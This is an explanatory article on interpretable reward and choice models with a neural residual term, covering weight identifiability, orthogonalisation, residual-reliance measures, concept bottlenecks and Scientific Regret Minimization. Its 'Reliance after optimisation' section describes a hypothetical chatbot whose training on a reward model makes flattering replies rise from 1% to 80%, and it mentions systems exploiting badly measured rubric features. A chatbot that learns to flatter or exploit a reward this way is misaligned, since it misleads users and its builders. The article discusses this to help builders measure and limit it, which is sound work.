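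Log-likelihood did favour the separate inputs, at −97 against −108 over the 200 test choices, but a builder can't rely on it as a warning. The model with shared inputs had more room to overfit, which would lower its score whatever happened to its weights. The equation with δ also shows that models with identical predictions can have completely different weights, so no test of predictions alone can show that the weights are meaningful.

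### Why weights shrink while their ratios often survive

In the simple weighted sum in the second row, both weights were off by 27%, but their ratio was off by only 16%, not much worse than the 11% for the true formula. Sifringer and colleagues cite Lee and Cramer, who found that a logit model can recover good ratios even when its formula is wrong.

Ana's apartments show why. Suppose the site doesn't measure noise, and noise is unrelated to rent, light and commute. In half of her pairs, noise adds 1.5 points to the lead of the apartment that the stated features favour, and in the other half it subtracts 1.5 points. If the stated features favour an apartment by one point, Ana chooses it 92% of the time when noise also favours it and 38% when noise counts against it. The average is 65%. A one-point lead would produce 73% if noise had no effect, and 65% corresponds to a lead of only 0.62 points.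 In a model that leaves out noise, Ana looks like someone with the same tastes who chooses less consistently.

All the weights shrink by roughly the same proportion, because the effect is the same whether the one-point lead came from light or from rent. Ana's weights of 0.4 per hour of sun and 0.5 per €100 of rent imply that she would pay €80 a month for an extra hour. If both weights fall to 62% of their true size, the implied price is still €80. A site explaining to Ana what its model has learned should therefore quote euros per hour of sun rather than the raw weights.

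Because of this shrinkage, weights tend to grow when a builder adds a good residual, even if there is no overlap, so a change in their size doesn't show that something has gone wrong. Fitting the stated features first also fixes the weights at their shrunken size. If r takes the stated features as inputs, it will then supply the missing 38%, which creates overlap. If it doesn't, the finished model will give rent, light and commute too little influence relative to noise. The builder can avoid both problems by fitting r together with one extra coefficient that multiplies the whole stated sum. This restores the size of the weights without changing their ratios.

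Ratios are less reliable when the missing factor is more closely related to some features than to others. If bright apartments are also quieter and the model omits noise level, the weight on light will include some of the value of quiet, and the €80 estimate will be too high.

The ratios between weights can change a lot on real data. Sifringer and colleagues analysed 9,036 answers from a Swiss survey about travelling by car, by train or on a proposed underground magnetic railway. In the plain logit, the weights imply that travellers would pay about 1.93 francs to save a minute. When a network handled everything except time, cost and frequency of service, the figure fell to about 1.06 francs. (The researchers' table lists the inverse ratios, 0.52 and 0.94.) Both weights grew, as expected when a model leaves less out, but the cost weight grew by a factor of 2.4 and the time weight by only 1.3.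 Nobody knows the true value, so we can't tell from the survey which figure is better. The researchers trust the new one more, partly because two conventional models that fitted the data better than the plain logit also gave figures closer to it.

### Separate inputs

The Learning Multinomial Logit preserves the meaning of its weights by keeping every attribute in the weighted sum out of the network. If the letting site puts rent, light and commute in the sum, and computes r from only the noise level, the floor and the neighbourhood, then changing the rent cannot change r, so the rent weight describes the whole effect of rent on the score.

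The two groups of inputs can be somewhat correlated. Sifringer and colleagues repeated their simulation with q increasingly correlated with p. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the weights were about as accurate as those from the true formula, and up to 0.8 they were still better than those from a plain logit. Above that, the network could use q as a stand-in for p. Very large networks also made the weights less accurate, because they overfitted the training choices.

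In *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020) object that under this rule the two parts cannot interact, and that the division between them is arbitrary. If a long commute bothers Ana less when there is a garage, and the garage is an input to r, the model cannot represent this. It also can't learn her 45-minute limit, because each additional ten minutes has the same effect in the weighted sum and the commute is not an input to r.

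How attributes are divided between the weighted sum and the network also affects the weights. In a version of the Swiss model with more attributes in the sum, the weight for holding an annual rail pass was 0.21, compared with 1.54 in the plain logit, and the weight for luggage changed sign. Sifringer and colleagues suspect that the plain model's weights were biased. Another possibility is that ticket type, one of the network's inputs, partly indicated who held a pass. The researchers found no problem in the correlations between variables, but the data record ticket types as arbitrary code numbers, so a correlation could easily miss a relationship with ticket type. In a smaller survey, with 1,089 answers for training, moving most attributes from the sum to the network made the model overfit and predict poorly.

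*ResLogit* (Wong and Farooq, 2019) does without the restriction. Its residual adjusts each option's score according to the attributes of the other options, so the model can account for a new bus line taking most of its passengers from a similar line rather than from cars. Wong and Farooq report that their weights are about as interpretable as a plain logit's. Because the weights and the residual use the same attributes, this should be tested in a simulation with known true weights, like that of Sifringer and colleagues.

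### Penalties and limits

A builder who wants to share inputs can discourage the residual from doing work that the weights could do. The usual way is to add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average of r²

Versions of the model that differ only by δ have the same prediction loss but different penalties. If the residual adds 0.3 points per hour of sun, moving that amount into the weight for light leaves the predictions unchanged and usually makes r smaller. Even a very slight penalty selects the δ that makes r − δ·φ smallest on average, which is the same as regressing r on the features by least squares and keeping only the part the regression can't explain. A heavy penalty also shrinks the useful part of the residual, such as Ana's dislike of noise.

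Even with a limit on its size, the residual can reverse many of the starting reward's rankings. Cao and colleagues derive a squared penalty from the assumption that the true reward is probably close to the starting reward. In practice, they replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps the residual r between −1 and 1 at each moment, and they scale the starting reward to have a standard deviation of 1. The residual can therefore reverse the ranking of any two moments whose starting rewards differ by less than 2. If those rewards followed a normal distribution, 84% of random pairs would be that close, which helps explain how the residual could overcome a starting reward with the wrong sign.

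*Theory-based residual neural networks* (2020) describes a related approach for travel choices, which multiplies the network's contribution by a small factor. With a factor of 0.008, the combined model kept the plain logit's sensible pattern, in which an option becomes less attractive as its cost and travel time rise, while a pure neural network was less regular. But in general, a small factor restrains a network only if something also limits the network's own output, since training can otherwise enlarge that output to compensate.

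### Orthogonalisation

Orthogonalisation removes from the residual everything that a linear function of the stated features could express, and adds it to the weights. It can be done after training. The builder runs the finished model on many pairs of options, regresses the differences in r on the differences in the features, and moves the result across:

m = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

new weights = w + m

new residual = r − m·φ

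X has a row for each pair and a column for each feature, and r in the first line is the list of residual differences. This is the equation with δ again, for one particular choice of δ, so no prediction changes. Rügamer and colleagues used a version of this correction on the joint data. In *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021) instead build the step into the network and apply it just before the last layer throughout training. They prove that this leaves only one way to divide the model's output between the linear part and the rest. In the example with Y = 2x + noise, the step changed the weight from 0.91 to 2.00.

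That 2.00 is almost the same as the 2.01 from ordinary regression because, in a linear model, orthogonalised weights are essentially the weights the builder would have found with no residual. When the model is fitted to choices, the main difference is that a good residual undoes the shrinkage. Orthogonalisation therefore makes the weights definite but keeps any bias from omitted variables.

Suppose an hour of sun is worth 0.4 points to Ana, and brighter apartments are also quieter, so each extra hour of sun comes with quiet worth another 0.2 points. If the site measures noise and gives it to r as a separate input, the weight for light will be close to 0.4, the value of an hour of sun at a given noise level. If the site orthogonalises the residual instead, the weight for light also includes the 0.2 for quiet and becomes 0.6.

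Both numbers are correct. The 0.6 is how much higher the score is, on average, for apartments with one more hour of sun. The 0.4 better answers whether Ana cares about sun. Orthogonalisation credits all the shared linear signal to the stated features by convention, and nothing in the choices justifies that. The convention also helps a builder who wants to show that a model depends mainly on its stated features, so it matters for any measure of residual reliance. Even with separate inputs, a weight isn't a causal effect. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) notes that the coefficients of these hybrid models describe only relationships in the observed data.

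The correction is also only linear. Ana refuses to commute for more than 45 minutes, and a straight line can't reproduce that cutoff. Much of its effect would therefore stay in the residual, and the commute weight would describe only part of the commute's effect. Rügamer and colleagues address this by giving the readable part a smooth curve for each feature as well as a weight, then removing both from the network. They tested the method on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome depended on a straight-line effect and a curve for each feature, plus the product of all ten. Although the network received every feature, the individual effects stayed in the readable part. The estimated curves were poor only when the noise was large relative to the signal.

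The result depends on which options are used for the regression. A residual that is unrelated to light among apartments in one city may be closely related to it in another, where the bright apartments are on main roads. The result also depends on the number of features. If there are at least as many independent features as observations, a weighted sum of the features can reproduce anything in the training data, so orthogonalisation leaves no residual there. For example, a site that fitted 60 features to one renter's 36 training choices would have no residual on those choices.

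### When the residual reads the whole text

Separate inputs are practical in a travel survey, where each attribute has its own column. With chatbots, the stated features usually come from the same text that the residual term uses. The reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* combines a language model's representation of the prompt and reply with four named features: length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity to the prompt. The language model can already detect a refusal or estimate the length from the text. The formula also multiplies the text representation by the features, so the effect of length varies with the text, and the length weight would not capture the whole effect even if the language model could not estimate length. Adding the named features raised a ranking score, on which guessing gets 0.5, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, but nothing in the fitting gives the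 four weights a definite meaning.

Separate inputs can contain the same information. Rügamer and colleagues predicted the prices of 3,504 Airbnb apartments in Munich by combining a readable part, whose inputs included the number of beds, the location and the review scores, with networks that processed the description and a photograph. Their method orthogonalises a network if it shares inputs with the readable part, and otherwise adds its output unchanged. It treats the photograph and description as separate inputs, even though a photograph can show the beds and a description can name the neighbourhood. This probably mattered little here, because the text and images had little to do with the predicted price. The software also lets users orthogonalise a network against any feature they choose, and a letting site should do that for every stated feature that its photographs or text might reveal.

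The same approach works for chatbot replies. A builder can score the stated features of each reply and orthogonalise the residual against those scores, whatever inputs the residual uses. But this removes only what the scores capture. Chen and colleagues' count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found a reply. If a builder used it to measure factuality, orthogonalisation would remove the count from the residual but leave nearly all of the real factuality there. The weight labelled "factuality" would then reflect the use of numbers and capitalised words. Better measures would move more of the real factuality into the labelled part of the model.

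### Leaving the residual out

One way to avoid overlap between the weights and a residual is to have no residual. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, propose Concept Bottleneck Reward Models, in which the whole reward passes through named concepts:

R = w(prompt)·c(prompt, reply)

One network scores the reply on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. Another sets the weight of each concept according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The researchers tested the design on UltraFeedback, a large collection of replies from 17 language models, and used a GPT-4o-based judge to label which of two replies was better on each concept. Labels are expensive, so they also compared ways of choosing which to collect. The model's concept scores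 improved faster when they chose the labels expected to reduce its uncertainty the most than when they chose at random, while its accuracy in predicting preferences was similar.

Such a model assigns all of the reward to named concepts, but the names may not be accurate. One of the ten concepts is helpfulness, which is broad enough to include most reasons for preferring a reply. The concept scores are also trained both to match the judge's labels and to predict preferences, so a score called "coherence" can include other qualities that people like. The overlap problem then occurs within the named features, where it is harder to detect.

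Han and colleagues also make the weights themselves flexible. In their model of travel choices, a network sets each traveller's weights from characteristics such as income, and constraints rule out absurd results, such as a preference for higher prices. A letting site could use the same design to make the commute weight depend on whether a renter owns a car, which a residual with separate inputs might be unable to do. The design would not account for noise from the bar under apartment A, because no set of weights on rent, light and commute can represent it.

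## How much of the model's judgement comes from the residual?

A letting site can print Ana's reward model on one line, with three weights, three features and a residual term r. She can follow the arithmetic, but if r determines most of her recommendations, she can't learn much from the weights about why she got them.

Debot and Marra separate two senses in which a model can be understandable. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow the function that produces the prediction, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules. A prediction is representation-interpretable if it depends only on inputs that people understand. A weighted sum with a dominant residual is functionally interpretable, but its predictions depend heavily on an input people don't understand. If the site used a neural network that received only rent, light and commute, its predictions would be representation-interpretable,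 but people couldn't follow the function. The site could truthfully tell Ana that nothing else affected her results, but couldn't explain how the three features combined.

You can judge the first property by looking at the formula. The second depends on how much the trained model uses r, so the site has to measure it.

### Switching the residual off

Debot and Marra's measure is the Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS. They run a classifier twice on each test case, once normally and once with the residual information replaced by a value that is the same for every case, such as its average over the training data. In the second run, only the named concepts can make one prediction differ from another. The score is the share of cases in which the two runs agree:

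SIS = cases with the same prediction in both runs / all cases

The score is easy to calculate for pairwise choices. If r is added to the weighted sum of the stated features, replacing it with any constant leaves only the difference between the two weighted sums, because the constant cancels when the model subtracts one apartment's score from the other's. The five invented pairs below start with the original apartments A and B, where the learned residual subtracts 1.5 points from A for the bar beneath it.

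| Stated lead of the first apartment | Residual lead | Total lead | Chance of choosing the first, residual on | Chance, residual off | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 | 33% | 69% | No |
| 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 88% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 86% | 57% | Yes |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 43% | 40% | Yes |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% | 45% | No |

The same apartment wins in three of the five pairs, so the SIS is 60%, and residual reliance, counted as the share of changed predictions, is 40%. This count leaves out the second and third pairs, where the residual moves the probability by 26 and 28 points without changing the winner. The average shift across the five pairs is 21 points. The site should also report this average, especially if it will train a system on the reward rather than just pick winners.

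An SIS of 60% can mean that the residual dominates, because even two unrelated models would agree on half of all two-way choices by chance. If the stated leads and residual leads are unrelated and normally distributed around zero, the SIS is 85% when the residual leads vary half as much as the stated leads, 75% when they vary equally, and 60% when the residual leads vary three times as much.

Comparing accuracy with and without the residual doesn't show how much of the model's judgement comes from the residual. Suppose the full model is right on 74% of pairs and the stated features alone are right on 64%. The residual might have changed 10% of predictions, all from wrong to right, or it might have changed 62%, correcting 36% and making 26% wrong.

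The SIS has sampling error as well. Hoeffding's inequality, which Debot and Marra use, bounds the chance that the score on n independent cases misses the true score by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the measured score. With the letting site's 400 test pairs, it extends about 7 points, or more once the site allows for clustering by renter.

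Overlap also affects the score, because two models with identical predictions can split the effect of light differently between the weight and the residual. The site should therefore orthogonalise the residual before measuring reliance, and report doing so. Debot and Marra would instead consider a low score caused by overlap deserved, because a person reading the model can't see that an unnamed number stands for sunlight. They contrast the SIS with an earlier measure of how much information the extra channel adds to the concepts. That measure gives a perfect score to a model that uses none of its named concepts and predicts entirely from a residual that re-encodes them.

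### Training the model to rely on it less

Debot and Marra also turn the comparison into a training penalty:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average distance between the predictions with the residual on and off

For a two-way choice, one suitable distance is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is 36 points in the first row of the table. A larger λ makes the model rely less on the residual, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

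Unlike a penalty on r², this penalty depends on the stated lead as well as the size of the residual. If the stated lead is 4 points and the residual takes off 1.5, the probability falls from 98% to 92%, and the penalty is small. If the stated lead is 0.8, the same residual incurs a penalty six times as large. A residual of a given size is therefore penalized most in close calls, where the stated features provide the least guidance and the residual may be most useful.

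The penalty was tested on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. One task was to predict whether a person looks young. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights in a linear model belonged to unnamed neurons in the extra channel. With the penalty, the largest weights belonged to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

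That is a small sacrifice, but the shift in weights is weaker evidence than the SIS. Unnamed neurons have no fixed scale, so a network can halve the weight on one and double its output without changing any prediction. The penalty also favours using named concepts as proxies for whatever correlates with them, so the weight for light may absorb some of the value of quiet, as it does after orthogonalisation. The model will then depend more on its stated features without matching Ana's reasons any better.

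In another task, classifiers added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities, which fully determine the sum. Flexible models trained with the penalty reached high accuracy without the extra channel, but those trained only for accuracy still relied on it.

Linear models on this task were either accurate but completely dependent on the extra channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra illustrate the problem with a simpler example, exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. In a weighted sum, the score with neither concept plus the score with both always equals the sum of the two single-concept scores. The single-concept scores therefore can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. An extra channel can solve this by encoding "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which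 the weighted sum then adds together.

Improving the readable formula is a better remedy in such cases. When the researchers gave one rule-based model rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate on the digit task and hardly needed its extra channel. Similarly, if r is large because Ana refuses commutes over 45 minutes, the site can add that limit to the formula.

### Removing what the residual duplicates

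Another approach, called disentangling, is to stop the residual from containing information that the concepts already carry. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this in image classifiers. The first penalises correlations between the concepts and the residual. The second, called whitening, transforms both during training so that they are less correlated. The third penalises an estimate of the mutual information between them, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

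The researchers then edited the classifiers' inputs in three ways: replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones, replacing them with the concepts of another image chosen at random, and replacing the residual with a random one. A model that uses its concepts should do better after the first change and much worse after the second. The table gives accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts describe features such as beak shape and are enough to identify the species.

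| Model | Unedited | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | |
| Unrestricted residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an unrestricted residual, the model barely used the concepts: giving it another bird's concepts lowered its accuracy by only four points. Testing only corrections would have missed this problem, because accuracy still rose to 93% when the model received the correct concepts. That test also can't distinguish whitening from the mutual-information penalty. Both reach 96% with corrected concepts, but the whitened model is still right 60% of the time with random ones.

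The two methods aimed at correlation left much of the duplication in place. Orthogonalisation may do the same, because it also removes only linear relationships. The mutual-information penalty worked better, but it lowered accuracy by three points here and by five in a study of knee X-rays, and its estimate can also miss some relationships.

Disentangling the residual from the concepts doesn't guarantee low reliance on the residual. In a test with 100 kinds of object, the only concepts were 20 broad categories, which could identify at most one object in five. Replacing the categories with random ones cut the model's accuracy from 60% to 8%, so the mutual-information penalty did make the model use them. But replacing the residual with a random one cut accuracy to 11%, so the model still needed the residual for nearly everything else. Debot and Marra point out that a residual can be completely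 unrelated to the concepts and still determine the prediction, just as noise could outweigh light in Ana's choices without being related to it. They add that disentangling isn't necessary either, because duplicated information in the residual does no harm if the model never uses it.

### What should happen when someone corrects a feature?

Suppose the site discovers that apartment A gets one hour of sun instead of five. Correcting the figure lowers the stated sum by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. But if the residual also uses the photographs and adds 0.2 points for each hour of sun it infers from the large windows, the score will still include 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points for sun that the apartment doesn't get.

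Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a residual that updates after a correction. Their model treats the concepts and the residual as jointly normal variables and learns how they vary together. For one feature and one residual number, the update is

change in residual = (covariance of residual and feature / variance of feature) × correction

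If the ratio in brackets is 0.2 points per hour, a correction of −4 hours lowers the residual by 0.8 points, which removes the leftover credit.

The researchers tested the design on image datasets from which they had removed most of the concepts. With 22 of 112 bird concepts, the model identified 68% of species, compared with 49% for a similar model without a residual. When the researchers supplied the correct values of all 22 concepts, accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier given only the correct concepts reached 85%, so the model was combining the corrections with information in its residual.

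The update mechanism wasn't enough by itself. Training also included a second loss that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts are set to their true values. Without this loss, a model with 20 residual numbers still responded to corrections, but one with 500 barely responded. With it, both responded strongly. The lesson for a letting site is to include apartments with carefully measured sunlight in the training data and to penalise errors on them after the correction.

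In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the residual should not alter the model's response to a concept, a property they call consistency. If changing a concept lowers the readable part's score by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by exactly 0.5 too. The residual should therefore stay the same after an edit, whereas Marcou and colleagues want it to change.

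Each rule suits a different kind of edit. If an apartment turns out to be darker than the listing suggested, that is new evidence, and the site should update its estimates of anything else it inferred from the same misleading photographs. Ana might instead ask how the score would change if the landlord cut down a tree. The apartment would get more sun, but the bar would be as loud as before, so the contribution from noise should not change. The site's developers need to decide which question they are answering before they edit the feature.

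In a plain sum, R = w·φ + r, consistency is automatic when someone edits the sunlight figure and leaves the photographs alone, because the score changes by exactly the weight times the edit. But the weight may be far too small if the residual accounts for part of light's effect. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require isolation, meaning that the residual must not influence how the readable part learns. Fitting the weights on the stated features first and then freezing them meets this requirement, but it also keeps the weights at their shrunken size.

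### Language models still need their residuals

Barbiero and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models that learned to predict the next word in simple stories through 623 named concepts. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of candidates a model has left for the next word, so lower is better. A model with no residual had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. Adding an unrestricted residual closed most of the gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third of its former effect on the next word. A residual designed for isolation and consistency made the effect about twice as large as the unrestricted one did, and gave the lowest perplexity of the concept-based models.

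The researchers conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Their results support this if interpretability means that concepts have a predictable effect. But when they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the model that never had one, so the model needed the unnamed information in the residual to write well. Most of the tradeoff therefore remains under Debot and Marra's second sense of interpretability.

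A much larger model gives a similar result. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, adds together about 33,000 named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed ones it learned by itself, and a residual. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version without the residual while choosing the design. Its capability fell enough that they kept the residual in the final model. During training, they randomly switched the residual off to discourage the model from depending on it.

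They measure reliance by size rather than by counting changed predictions. For each predicted word, they add up the absolute contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual, then calculate the share that comes from the concepts. The figure for Steerling-8B is 87.6%. However, this counts the unnamed concepts as part of the interpretable share, so it doesn't tell us how much of a prediction rests on concepts with human labels. For a reward model, a stricter version would be

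stated share = |stated lead| / (|stated lead| + |residual lead|)

In the original pair of apartments, the residual's share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.5), or 35%. The site should calculate this share from leads rather than the scores of single apartments, because adding a constant to every apartment's residual would change those scores without changing any choice.

Most of the evidence on residual reliance comes from image classification or language modelling, not from reward models. Reward models with the same structure do exist. *CoRe* (2026), for example, trains simulated robots with a formula written by a language model plus a residual that a neural network computes from images. The SIS would apply directly to pairs of robot behaviours. But people's choices are noisy, unlike a bird's species, so the 0.2-point drop on CelebA may be a poor guide to the drop for a reward model. Developers also train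 other systems to score as highly as possible on reward models, which they rarely do with classifiers.

### Reliance after optimisation

A reward model may hardly use its residual on ordinary comparisons and still let it steer the system trained on the reward. Training changes which outputs the system produces. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a common form of training aims for a policy (the system's way of choosing outputs) that reweights the original one:

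new probability of an output ∝ original probability × exp(R / T)

Here T is a temperature, and a lower T means stronger optimisation. Optimisation makes high-reward outputs much more common, including those that were too rare to matter in the original data.

Suppose half of a chatbot's ordinary replies answer the question directly, which adds 2 points to the stated sum. One reply in a hundred contains flattery, which adds 6 points through the residual, and the two traits occur independently. The residual differs in only about 2% of pairs of ordinary replies, so the SIS is at least 98%. Optimisation with T = 1 raises the share of direct replies from 50% to 88% and the share of flattering replies from 1% to 80%. The average reward rises by 5.5 points, 86% of which comes from the residual.

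Optimisation doesn't always make the residual change the winner more often. If the stated sum and the residual are unrelated and both follow normal distributions, reweighting raises their averages but not their spreads, so the residual changes the winner as often among optimised pairs as among ordinary ones. The danger comes from rare outputs with a very high residual, and from stated features that reach a ceiling. For example, once every reply answers directly, directness no longer distinguishes them, and the residual determines which one wins.

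To measure reliance again, the builder should pair each optimised reply with an ordinary reply to the same prompt. In the example, the residual differs in about 80% of these pairs. Comparing optimised replies only with each other can be misleading. At T = 0.5, 99.9% of them contain flattery, so the residual is the same in nearly every pair and the SIS returns to almost 100%.

For each pair, the builder can calculate how much of the increase in reward comes from r and whether the same reply would win without it. Repeating this at several strengths of optimisation would show when the residual starts to dominate. For a first look, instead of doing a full training run, the builder can generate 100 ordinary replies per prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. In the example, that reply would contain flattery 63% of the time.

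High reliance doesn't prove that the residual is wrong, because people might prefer the replies it favours. To find out, the builder needs fresh human choices between the optimised and ordinary replies. It also helps to train a second policy with the residual off, so that people can compare the two policies' replies. A system with low reliance can still be unsafe, because it can exploit stated features that are badly measured, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical rubrics.

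A penalty that keeps reliance on the residual low for ordinary pairs may stop working on optimised ones. In controlled tests, Barbiero and colleagues found that constraints imposed through the training loss held only approximately, and only for data like the training data, while constraints built into the model's structure held everywhere. The builder can therefore add optimised pairs to the penalty's training data and repeat this as the policy changes, or put a hard limit on the residual. If the chatbot's residual could never add more than 1 point, optimisation at T = 1 would raise the share of flattering replies from 1% to less than 3%. But the limit would also prevent the residual from giving full weight to something people care about a great deal but forgot to mention.

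## What can the residual reveal about missing features?

A large residual shows that the letting site's formula leaves something out, but doesn't identify what is missing. Ana's residual might account for the noise from the bar or her 45-minute limit on commuting, or it might correct for the site's poor sunlight estimates. Each needs a different fix, so the site should find out which one applies before adding a feature.

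| What the residual contains | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Ana picks carelessly between similar apartments | Train the residual separately on two halves of the choices. If it has learned only randomness, the two versions will disagree about new apartments |
| A curve or interaction in stated features | Ana refuses commutes over 45 minutes | Use decision trees to predict the residual of new apartments from rent, light and commute alone |
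| Errors in scoring a feature | The site estimates sunlight from window size | Measure sunlight properly in some apartments and compare the residual with the errors |
| Context | Commute matters when Ana moves for a job but not for a summer let | Offer the same pair in both situations |
| Differences between people | Ana hates living above a bar and Ben enjoys it | Test whether a renter's own residual predicts her new choices better than another renter's does |
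| An unnamed feature | Nobody listed noise | Name it, score it, add it to the sum and see whether the residual shrinks |

The check for randomness should come first, because there is no point in explaining a pattern that a second sample doesn't reproduce. The next two checks need no new choices. Ana's weight for light is 0.4, so in the sunlight check, a residual that corrects the site's estimates should fall by about 0.4 points for each hour of sun the site has overestimated.

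Differences between people are easy to miss because they can cancel out. If half the renters like living above a bar and half hate it, a residual trained on everyone's choices may not pick up the feature. To find features people disagree about, Movva and colleagues let each person's weights vary around the average in a dataset of judgements on chatbot replies. The weight on paragraphs over bulleted lists varied most, by a wide margin. Most people disliked paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% preferred them. Giving each person their own weight on that feature, estimated from as few as 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices slightly but reliably.

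### When the missing part is context

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot carrying things across a kitchen. Its owner wants it to stay away from a hot stove but doesn't care how close it gets to a cold one. A reward with a single weight on distance from the stove will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and a residual will make up the difference.

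Adding stove temperature to the weighted sum would not help, even though someone who inspected that residual might conclude that temperature was the missing feature. When the owner compares two paths past the same stove, the temperature is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference in reward. Temperature affects the comparison only by changing how much distance counts.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore replace each feature with a calibrated version, a small neural network that takes in the original feature and the whole situation:

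R = Σ wᵢ · φ′ᵢ(φᵢ, situation)

When the stove is off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere in the kitchen. To train it, the researchers show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or whether there is no difference. She doesn't have to say which situation she prefers overall, so her answers don't mix distance from the stove with everything else she cares about.

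In simulations, when only five to ten ordinary preferences were available, rewards built on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than rewards built on a general-purpose learned representation. The simulated people chose according to a weighted sum of calibrated features, which favours the method. In a study with 12 real people, each participant answered 100 questions about each of two features. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, with little further improvement after 50 questions. Six participants broadly agreed on how one piece of context, a utensil's sharpness, should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations.

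Movva and colleagues found that mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points in one dataset, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model that gave "mentions sustainability" a fixed negative weight would penalise it even in answers to questions about the environment.

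### Scientific Regret Minimization

Suppose that the site has ruled out the other explanations, or wants to find several at once. It could read through the choices its formula got wrong, but many of those will be random. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose looking only at errors that a better model would have avoided. Their method has five steps:

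1. Fit a readable choice model and a neural network to the same large set of choices.
2. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
3. Look for a principle that explains a group of these cases.
4. Add the principle to the readable model as a new term and refit it.
5. Repeat until the readable model predicts about as well as the network.

The second step compares the readable model with the network rather than with people's choices. To see why this helps, take the apartments A and B again. The stated features give A a 69% chance, but with the noise from the bar the true chance is 33%. A single choice is either 1 or 0, so it is a long way from any forecast near the middle. The average squared gap between choices and the readable model is

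(f − g)² + f(1 − f)

where f is the true probability and g is the model's forecast. For A and B that is 0.13 + 0.22 = 0.35. For a pair that really is a coin flip, and that the model correctly calls a coin flip, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The bad forecast barely stands out from the perfect one. If a network has learned the true probabilities, the squared gap between the two models is 0.13 for the first pair and zero for the second.

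A real network makes errors too. If n is its forecast, the squared gap becomes

(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

The last two terms replace the randomness in people's choices, so the comparison improves once the network's errors are small enough. Nobody can calculate those errors without knowing f, so Agrawal and colleagues took the network to be good enough once it predicted better than the readable model. The middle term can also hide the readable model's mistakes, because if the network makes the same mistake, the two will agree and the case won't appear on the list.

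### The Moral Machine

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. They used 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The readable model gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor and a dog, and added up the values on each side. It also had a penalty for making the car swerve and another for saving people who were crossing illegally.

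The largest gap between the readable model and people's choices came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, while the readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In the 44 most similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. With 649 participants, chance would normally move the figure by only a few points, so a fault in the data seems more likely than bad luck. Either way, the network was a better guide than the raw choices, because a researcher relying on those choices would have started with this dilemma and looked for a reason why people prefer pets.

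The largest gaps between the two models were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which a human crossed illegally and an animal crossed legally. An earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), gives an example from a slightly different subset of the data. A car was heading for a pregnant woman and could swerve into a cat. The readable model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, the network predicted 80%, and 78% did. In the readable model, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seemed instead to follow a rule of putting humans before animals, whoever was breaking the law. A second group of dilemmas suggested a similar rule favouring the young over the old.

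| Model | What the researchers added | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 75.6% |
| Round 1 | Six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Round 2 | More contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and finer age groups | 76.4% |
| Round 3 | Combinations of two principles | 76.4% |
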